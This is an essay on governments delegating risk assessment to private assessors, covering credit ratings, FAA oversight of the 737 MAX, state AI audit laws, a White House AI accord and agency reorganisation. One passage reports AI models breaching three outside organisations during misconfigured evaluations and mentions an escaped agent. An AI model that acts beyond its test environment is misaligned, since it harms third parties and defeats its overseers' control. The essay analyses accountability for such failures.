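Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. Around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because subscribers could easily pass ratings on to people who had not paid. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two largest agencies, which switched at different times. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average.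 Afterward, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

A company that issues an occasional bond has little influence over a rating agency, but the few large banks that arranged most mortgage securities deals had more. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one with the most favorable assessment, and an agency generally earned its full fee only if the deal went ahead with its rating. Moody's revenue from rating such structured products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total revenue that year.

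The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. A Senate inquiry led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, which looked only at securities backed by subprime loans, found that rating agencies had cut 93% of the AAA ratings from 2006 and 91% of those from 2007 to junk status.

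A downgraded security may still pay what it owes, however. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) traces the payments on privately issued mortgage securities. By the end of 2013, the AAA-rated ones had lost an average of 2.3%, and the subprime ones among them had done particularly well. Government support for the economy probably reduced those losses. Even if the original ratings were less wrong than the downgrades suggest, the downgrades themselves did damage, because rules and contracts tied capital and collateral requirements to ratings. AIG, for example, had to hand over cash when its own rating fell.

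### What the SEC could see, and who answered

Before 2006 the SEC had no clear legal power to inspect a rating agency as such. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of that year created a registration system and allowed inspections, but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC could check whether an agency followed its own procedures, even if those procedures were poor. SEC staff examined the three largest agencies in 2007 and 2008, after the agencies had issued the ratings, and found that they had struggled with the volume of complex deals and had not always documented their decisions.

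No public body was responsible for ensuring that the credit ratings used in its rules were accurate. A bank examiner could rely on the letter grade, the SEC could rely on the rating agencies' procedures, and the agencies could call their ratings opinions, which American courts often protect as free speech. An SEC rule also exempted the agencies from the liability that accountants and other experts face when a company cites them in the documents for a securities sale.

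S&P eventually settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled for about $864 million in 2017. The settlements compensated governments for past ratings but didn't make any regulator responsible for future ones.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act removed

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its regulations with its own standard of creditworthiness, a process that took several years. Banking regulators now require a bank to judge for itself whether a borrower has an adequate capacity to repay, and the SEC removed ratings from its main money-market fund rule in 2015. The act also created an SEC Office of Credit Ratings, which must inspect every registered rating agency each year.

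Congress had less success in making the agencies liable. The act abolished their exemption from expert liability, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers cite their ratings. Sales of some asset-backed securities stalled because an SEC rule required the ratings to appear in the sale documents. Within days the SEC's staff said they would not enforce that requirement. The act also asked the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign each structured deal to an agency, so that issuers could not choose their own. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system.

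Reliance on ratings fell much more in federal regulations than in practice. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still issue roughly 95% of the outstanding ratings from registered agencies. When the Federal Reserve set up programmes to buy corporate bonds in March 2020, it used the major agencies' ratings to decide which companies qualified. The Dodd-Frank Act had not forbidden this, since it applied to regulations, and the Fed had no obvious other way to sort thousands of borrowers within weeks. State insurance regulators, whom the act did not bind, still use ratings to set the capital that insurers hold against most corporate bonds.

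Those state regulators did replace ratings for mortgage securities. From 2009 their national association hired the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses on them. The assessors were still private, but the regulators now chose them. Removing the ratings did not make the rule safer, because the replacement required less capital. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022) that insurers no longer had to hold capital against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers became more likely to keep downgraded ones, and later bought more of the risky new ones.

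### How the aviation authority delegates

American aviation has relied on private assessors for even longer, with much stronger public control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets federal safety standards for airliners, and each new design needs an FAA type certificate showing that it meets them. The manufacturer submits plans for proving that each part of the design complies, and the FAA decides which findings its own engineers will make and which it will delegate. For a delegated finding, a qualified employee of the manufacturer reviews the tests and calculations and signs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then issues the certificate.

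For decades, the FAA appointed these representatives individually, though the manufacturer paid them. A 2005 rule allowed the agency to authorise a whole organisation under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing received one in 2009 and began selecting the people in its certification unit, who reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

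### How knowledge of the 737 MAX was split

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and that plane crashed too. The two crashes killed 346 people.

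Boeing originally designed its MCAS software for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let one activation move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. According to a timeline published by the Transportation Department's Inspector General in 2020, Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The training staff agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

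Three inquiries described the same failure from different sides:

- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing knew too little about the software to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of its certification unit.
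- The House transportation committee's majority staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, which he found catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.
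- The Inspector General's February 2021 report found weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and in how it managed the risks of delegation, and made 14 recommendations.

The FAA had the authority to act throughout, but before the Lion Air crash it mainly lacked information. Between that crash and the second, it reminded airlines of an emergency procedure but did not use its authority to ground the plane while Boeing rewrote the software. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

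Boeing faced more consequences for the deaths than the FAA did. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to defer prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. After a dispute over whether Boeing had kept the agreement, a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025 at the government's request. Congress questioned the FAA's leaders, but no FAA official faced charges.

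### The case for delegation

Ending delegation would be expensive. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing all the certification work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The Government Accountability Office had estimated in 2004 that designees carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. More funding might not be enough, because the engineers who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it.

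The safety record is good too. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The FAA delegated findings to company staff throughout. The decline shows that heavy delegation is compatible with very high safety, though it doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer, because better engines, radar and pilot training also contributed. In January 2020, a committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes advised improving the delegation system instead of dismantling it.

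Delegation did not cause every mistake. FAA employees themselves approved the pilots' manual that omitted MCAS, relying on incomplete information from the manufacturer. This could have happened without delegation.

### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. For large airliners, the FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for its certification unit. Unit members may speak directly to FAA specialists, and a company supervisor who interferes with their work can face a fine. The manufacturer must disclose any system that can manoeuvre the plane without a pilot's command. The FAA must itself check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features.

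In February 2024, a panel required by the act reported on Boeing's safety culture, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel thought Boeing's reorganised certification unit was better protected against interference, but noted that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision. It also faulted the FAA for failing to act effectively on repeated problems with Boeing's records of removed parts.

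The missing bolts were a manufacturing error, so the rules on delegated design findings had little to do with them. But the case weakens the idea that having a public agency sign the certificate is enough. Since 2019 the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, including the Alaska Airlines plane, and the missing bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too "hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

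The FAA then limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, which it raised to 42 in October 2025, and put more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for Boeing's violations around the time of the accident. In one violation, the FAA said, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a plane that the member thought did not comply, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The same month, the FAA again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates, in alternate weeks, while its own inspectors handled the others. It had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. Delegation to Boeing continues under the terms of the 2020 act, but the FAA can narrow it without asking Congress.

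### State laws on AI auditors

AI governance has no equivalent of the FAA's type certificate, and most outside checks on frontier models have depended on the developer's invitation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that developers write this policy themselves and that the requirement doesn't oblige them to have an audit.

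Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The state doesn't have to approve the choice, and the act doesn't address dismissal, so a developer could presumably replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

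The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general then receive a redacted report. Even if they ask for access, the developer may make the redactions the act permits. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

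The scope of an audit matters as much as who hires the auditor. The act requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and lets the developer define the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following that framework. A developer that promises less could therefore pass more easily. Congress put the SEC in a similar position in 2006 by letting it inspect how credit ratings were made but not regulate the methods.

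The Illinois audit still improves on voluntary assessment. It must take place every year, an identifiable person must sign it, and it must evaluate the developer's internal controls. A developer that ignores its own framework also commits a violation, so an auditor who truthfully reports this could give the attorney general a reason to sue.

California instead chose to regulate the assessors, through two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The assessed company may pay the organization at market rates, again provided that payment does not depend on the result.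 But no company has to hire one. The organizations must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but need not report what they found in any particular model.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, including advanced safety standards that exceed the legal minimum. Under the final law, the agency instead considers existing standards when it decides who is qualified to assess.

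From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor can't evaluate its own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule. The prospect of a job after the audit could influence an auditor in much the same way as an offer during it. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to respond. The audit report goes to the company.

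| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an assessor? | Yes, annually from 2028 | No; other state laws may require audits | Only by voluntary promise |
| Who selects it? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer, whatever the result | Assessed company, whatever the result | Not specified |
| Who can remove it? | Not specified, so presumably the developer | State can end its designation or registration; laws are silent on dismissal by the client | Not specified, so presumably the developer |
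| What does a public body receive? | Redacted audit report | Information about assessors and their methods | Nothing specified |

Illinois requires an assessment but can't reject the assessor. California doesn't require one, although it can remove a bad assessor. A law that combined Illinois's requirement with California's removal power would cover more of the task than either state does now. Further legislation may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and the article described California's laws as groundwork for later requirements.

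### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether both work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

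Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. The outside auditor reports to a board committee, so the accord does create a forum that can question the company's managers and change their pay or jobs. But directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company, and they may reasonably give less weight to harm to outsiders.

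The signatories have since accepted dates. After meeting officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum internal standards by the same January date. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the audit because the accord doesn't promise that anyone outside the company will see it.

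In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. In the same article, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies were also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. An official at CAISSI, the federal testing centre, might reasonably leave the testing of a model to the company's auditor, while the auditor might assume that CAISSI was handling anything related to national security.

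Supporters can fairly reply that a voluntary audit next month is worth more than a mandatory one that Congress may never require. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That sentence is a weak sign by Luciano Floridi's criteria for whether a voluntary text is on its way to becoming law, because it sets no timetable for legislation. The new dates and the named companies are somewhat stronger signs.

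### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulator for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and their fees fund most of its work. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

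A self-regulator for AI could pay staff more than a government agency does, recruit from the laboratories and update its rules as models change. It would also reduce shopping for lenient auditors, because members could not switch to another assessor.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the comparison omits what makes FINRA work. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has passed over almost a century, as well as its own rules. The SEC must approve most of those rules and can overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so leaving means giving up that business. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If an AI version had no similar agency behind it, no one could overrule its decisions when they were too lenient, and it might have no lawful way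 to enforce strict penalties.

Other critics disagree about how well FINRA works. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system of public regulation. The campaign group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC above it, and expects an AI body without a regulator above it to do worse. Ramzanali and Lenhart's legal point holds even though they favour a new expert agency and so have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternatives. A supporter of Hassabis's plan could accept their point and ask Congress to create the public supervisor first.

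They also describe a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers and that later leaked. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting while letting companies pay their own evaluators. Critics thought the bill set the threshold for blocking a dangerous model so high that no one would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. A federal law of this kind could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. The Illinois act itself allows a more limited substitution, by letting a developer comply through a federal regime that the state judges at least substantially equivalent.

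### Who was responsible for the test environment

Tests involving outside assessors can also create risks. In 2026, AI models reached the systems of outside companies during tests run with Irregular, a security contractor for AI developers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

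When a developer supplies a model and a contractor helps to run the test, either might think the other has checked that the environment is closed. Their contract may settle who pays for a mistake, but in the opening example of the escaped agent, no American agency had a duty to inspect the environment beforehand. The government was not formally relying on the contractor's judgement either, so no regulator had delegated a task that it could take back. The developer is easier to hold responsible, because it decides whether to supply the model and can refuse until it has verified the environment itself.

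The new state laws would help in limited ways. California could end the designation of a verification organisation whose cybersecurity had lapsed, and AB 1405 would bar an auditor from auditing a test environment it had built. But neither law licenses test environments, and neither would cover a contractor that doesn't seek designation or conduct legally required audits.

### When delegation kept a public owner

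The FAA delegated the work of assessing aircraft but remained responsible for the risk, because it set the standard, issued the certificate and could ground the plane. Financial regulators gave up both the assessment and the decision when credit ratings took effect automatically, since no official could then refuse one. A public body that wants to remain responsible for a risk therefore needs its own standard and a decision that it must make itself.

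A regulator that relies on private assessors also needs to see the evidence behind their verdicts. The FAA met the other conditions in 2016 and still failed, because different people held the facts about MCAS and too few of the agency's own engineers were in a position to put them together. The 2020 act addresses this by providing for direct contact between company representatives and FAA specialists and by making disclosure mandatory. Both measures require enough public staff to understand the information they receive.

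The best evidence on how to choose and pay assessors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid it from a central fund, and sent someone else to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

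The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the chance that an AI model will escape its developer's control, and two honest evaluators might test the same model and disagree. Still, repeating a sample of tests would at least expose an auditor who had not done the work, and assigning auditors from a central list would remove their fear of losing a client.

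Illinois could come closest to meeting these conditions without creating a new agency. It would have to set minimum contents for a developer's safety framework, take the power to reject or assign the auditor, and give its own experts the unredacted report. It would also need to specify which official must respond when an audit finds a serious danger. The White House Accord would need a larger change, because no public body is responsible for deciding what to do when one of the Accord's auditors reports a failure.

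## Mergers, lead agencies and legal duties to act: audits and reorganisation studies

A government that wants to make one body responsible for a risk can go further than creating a council, which leaves every agency in place, or appointing an outside auditor, which leaves the decision to others. It can merge agencies, split an agency whose tasks conflict, name a lead agency, or make an agency's task a legal duty. The United States has tried all of these, mostly after disasters.

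### Twenty-two agencies in one department

In 2002 Congress responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by creating the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which absorbed 22 existing agencies. It was the largest federal reorganisation in 55 years, according to Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021). The department took in border control, airport screening, the Coast Guard and disaster relief. The FBI and the CIA stayed outside it, although their failure to share what they knew about the hijackers had been a main criticism of the government. Congress addressed that problem in 2004 by creating a director of national intelligence.

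GAO, the federal audit office, put the merger on its list of high-risk government operations in January 2003, before the department had opened. The department's computer and financial systems were still on the list in 2025. Coordination also took longer than the reorganisation. In 2019 GAO described the department's chemical-defence programmes as fragmented and asked for a strategy to connect them, although they had shared a secretary for 16 years. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* includes an open recommendation that the department check whether its research centres are proposing overlapping projects. The merger gave the secretary the power to order agencies to work together, but somebody still had to notice each problem and use that power.

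A merger can also weaken work that doesn't fit the new department's main purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency reported directly to the president until it was merged into a department focused on terrorism, where it also lost some of its work on preparing for disasters. After the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress returned much of that work and restricted the department secretary's power to remove it again. The merger was only one possible cause of the poor response, since inexperienced leaders and local failures also contributed.

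Congress did not merge its own oversight of the Department of Homeland Security. *Stopping the Chaos*, a reform proposal from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, reports that the number of committees and subcommittees involved in this oversight grew from 86 to 108. The National Research Council's *108 Congressional Committees Oversee the Department of Homeland Security* (2012) gives the same total, and the Atlantic Council (2020) counted more than ninety. Supporters of consolidation produced some of these figures, and the later decline may only reflect a different way of counting. A member told the House Rules Committee (2014) that many of the committees had no significant role in national security.

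The 9/11 Commission asked Congress to create a single main point of oversight for homeland security. *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, 2019) reports that this was the only recommendation nobody had addressed 15 years later. Members of Congress gain publicity and campaign money from their committee seats, so few want to give up their share of a prominent subject. The Atlantic Council proposed one committee in each chamber to write the department's laws. But Good Authority points out that even changing the formal rules might do little, because officials called parliamentarians decide which committee receives a bill, and their past decisions guide later ones.

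A merged agency can answer to dozens of committees and still face few questions about a particular action. One reason is what Good Authority calls "jurisdictional underlap", where neither of two committees has authority over a matter, or neither recognises that it has. Its example comes from 2020, when the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office sent reports about journalists to law enforcement officers in Portland, Oregon, and Congress provided little oversight. Party loyalty could also explain the lack of scrutiny in that case.

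### Splitting the offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which supervised the Deepwater Horizon rig, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their income and regulated their safety. A month after the 2010 explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered its break-up because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). He reasoned that an agency that earns money from drilling has an incentive not to slow it down. One new bureau took over leasing, another safety, and a separate office collected the money.

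Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, disputed that this conflict was the main cause of the failure. Until 1982 two agencies had divided the offshore work, and a House committee blamed the division for "problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The government was also losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in uncollected royalties. When the Interior Department created MMS to fix these problems, it put the revenue staff in Colorado and the offshore staff near the Gulf of Mexico. The two groups had therefore worked apart for 28 years before the formal split.

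Carrigan put more weight on politics. Between 1995 and 2009, Congress passed laws on offshore oil that mainly encouraged exploration or raised revenue, and presidents of both parties supported more drilling. Over the same period Congress almost stopped asking the agency about safety rules:

| Period | Hearings at which MMS or its successors testified | Hearings that covered regulation |
|---|---|---|
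| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 |

Even the one hearing in the second period dealt mostly with drilling on land. MMS had the duty, information and power to act, but the forum that should have questioned it had lost interest. A regulator with no other mission might also have grown lax under the same conditions.

The break-up also changed little in practice. A task force listed 49 ways the leasing and safety bureaus depended on each other and arranged for all of them to continue. The bureaus kept sharing a computer system and a New Orleans office, where staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a question. Other reforms probably mattered more. The government asked for 36% more money for the offshore regulators than it had originally planned for 2011. It also required companies to adopt safety management plans, which MMS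 had been discussing with the industry since the early 1990s.

Carrigan's evidence is strongest against the idea that revenue collection corrupted safety work. It is weaker on leasing, because the staff who leased the seabed worked closely with those who inspected the rigs, and a wish to keep leases moving could easily have influenced inspections. Norway and the UK had separated these functions years earlier. The new safety bureau also has its own director and budget, so Congress at least knows which official to call to testify. The GAO review that found so little change was published in July 2012, less than a year after the split. But in 2016 GAO again found long-standing weaknesses in the bureau's investigations and enforcement.

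Carrigan's later book, *Structured to Fail?*, challenged the same explanation for the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. If he is right, an AI testing institute that no longer had to promote industry would lose one possible excuse for leniency, but it wouldn't become strict unless somebody kept asking about safety.

### Naming a leader for biodefence

Biodefence covers protection against natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons, so it involves more than a dozen federal departments and agencies. In 2015 a privately funded panel of former officials, now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reported that nobody was in charge of it. The panel's first recommendation was to put the vice president in charge, because the vice president could settle disputes between departments and had influence with the president.

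No president did this in advance. Congress required a national biodefence strategy in 2016, and the first Trump administration published one in 2018, making the health secretary chair of a cabinet committee. In February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading, GAO found that the committee had no clear process for making joint decisions and had not settled who was responsible for what. The health secretary led the White House task force until late February, when Vice President Mike Pence took over, and in March the emergency management agency began running the federal response.

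The government had therefore adopted the panel's main idea, but only after the emergency had started. Pence's appointment is a poor test of that idea, since much of a leader's value lies in preparing plans and stockpiles beforehand. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, is more encouraging. It had two named heads, billions of dollars and one goal that anyone could check, and people were receiving vaccines by December 2020. It shows that leaders with money can get results, though most of biodefence has no such clear endpoint.

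In 2021 the commission reported that the government had completed only 3 of the 87 actions the commission had proposed in 2015. The Biden administration moved leadership of the strategy to the National Security Council in 2022. That December, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, which opened in 2023. The commission again asked for stronger White House leadership in 2024. The second Trump administration then left the office almost without staff. The law still provided for a leader, but a president could decline to appoint one or ignore the one appointed. Gerald Parker, the National Security Council's senior biosecurity official, resigned in July 2025.

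The health department has long been the lead agency for public health emergencies, so an unclear lead is only part of the problem. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) reported GAO's conclusion that the department's poor leadership had "hindered" the responses to COVID-19 and the 2022 mpox outbreak. In February 2026 GAO found that the department had no formal way to coordinate its preparedness programmes for health departments and for hospitals, although it had one before 2020. The agencies responsible for the national stockpile of medical supplies had still not set out their roles in a formal document.

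Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. The health department was the UK's designated lead for pandemics, but a pandemic also closes schools, borders and businesses. The inquiry recommended that the government stop using a single lead department for emergencies of that size and put the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, in charge.

Naming one body works in the volunteer's dilemma because it changes what the others expect. Biodefence officials have watched the lead role move between offices with almost every administration, so they have little reason to plan around the current leader. A department that dislikes a decision can wait until the lead changes again.

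### Deadlines, explanations and residual mandates

Reorganisation changes who has a power. A legal duty changes what happens to an agency that doesn't use it.

An American agency can usually decline to act without justifying itself to a judge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court told courts to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A statutory deadline removes much of that protection. If Congress requires a rule by 1 June, someone harmed by the delay can sue on 2 June, and the court can order the agency to issue the rule. But the court can't dictate the rule's contents, and in a 2004 case the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires. A court could probably enforce a statute telling an agency to publish rules on AI test environments within a year, but a statute telling it to keep AI safe would probably be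 too vague.

Agencies miss many statutory deadlines. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute reported in *Statutory Deadlines in Environmental Legislation* (1985) that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that deadlines made agencies act sooner, though the effect was modest.

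A deadline may also make an agency hurry. After Congress linked drug companies' fees to faster reviews in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration approved many drugs just before their review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that these drugs later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency's staff disputed the data.

Comply-or-explain rules work through embarrassment, because critics can quote an agency's reasons for refusing if something goes wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't issue binding orders, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That doesn't prove the rule works, because the board may avoid proposals it knows will fail, and some of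 its successes took decades. It pressed for automatic braking on trains long before a 2008 collision in California killed 25 people. Congress then ordered railways to install it by the end of 2015 but later extended the deadline, and the railways had working systems in December 2020.

Agencies must tell Congress what they will do about GAO's recommendations, but Congress does not have to reply to GAO's suggestions. Since 2011, agencies have carried out 74% of GAO's recommendations on duplication and cost savings, while Congress has fully acted on 43% of the suggestions it received. The duty to reply may explain part of the difference, but passing a law is also harder than changing an office procedure.

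A residual mandate makes one body responsible for whatever no other body covers. It removes the excuse that a risk is somebody else's job, but its effect depends heavily on the wording. American consumer-product law excludes boats that the Coast Guard could regulate, even if it does not. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) reports that, as a result, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the consumer product regulator should oversee some boating equipment, and unsafe products could go unregulated.

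Under workplace safety law, by contrast, the Labor Department covers working conditions unless another federal agency actually exercises its authority over them. In 1997 an explosion on a drilling barge in Louisiana killed four workers. The company argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate the barge. In 2002 the Supreme Court disagreed and let the Labor Department's penalties stand, because the Coast Guard had issued no rules on the conditions in question. A mandate worded this way applies when another agency has not used its authority, as well as when no other agency has any.

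But the penalties came after the deaths, and a court case can't show how many accidents a residual mandate prevents. An agency responsible for everything other agencies don't cover will rarely have experts on all of it. Other agencies may do less once they know a backstop exists, as William Buzbee's theory would predict. A residual mandate for frontier AI would mainly establish whom to blame unless it came with its own budget and technical staff.

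### Why auditors find duplication more easily than gaps

GAO sorts shared work into three categories. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works on the same broad national need and could serve the public better. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that they do the same things or provide the same services to the same people. For example, thirteen agencies fight consumer scams without a common strategy or an agreed estimate of the number of victims. GAO called their efforts fragmented and overlapping, and asked the FBI to lead work on a strategy.

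GAO judges how well agencies cooperate against eight practices, which it revised in *Government Performance Management* (2023). Agencies should define common outcomes, ensure accountability, bridge their different cultures, sustain leadership, clarify roles, include the relevant participants, pool resources and information, and put their agreements in writing. The 2005 version, in GAO's *Best Practices and Leading Practices in Collaboration*, had no separate item on leadership. In a 2022 written agreement, two defence agencies that were both developing missile-tracking satellites agreed that one would build the operational ones, which GAO expects to save about $3.8 billion by 2029.

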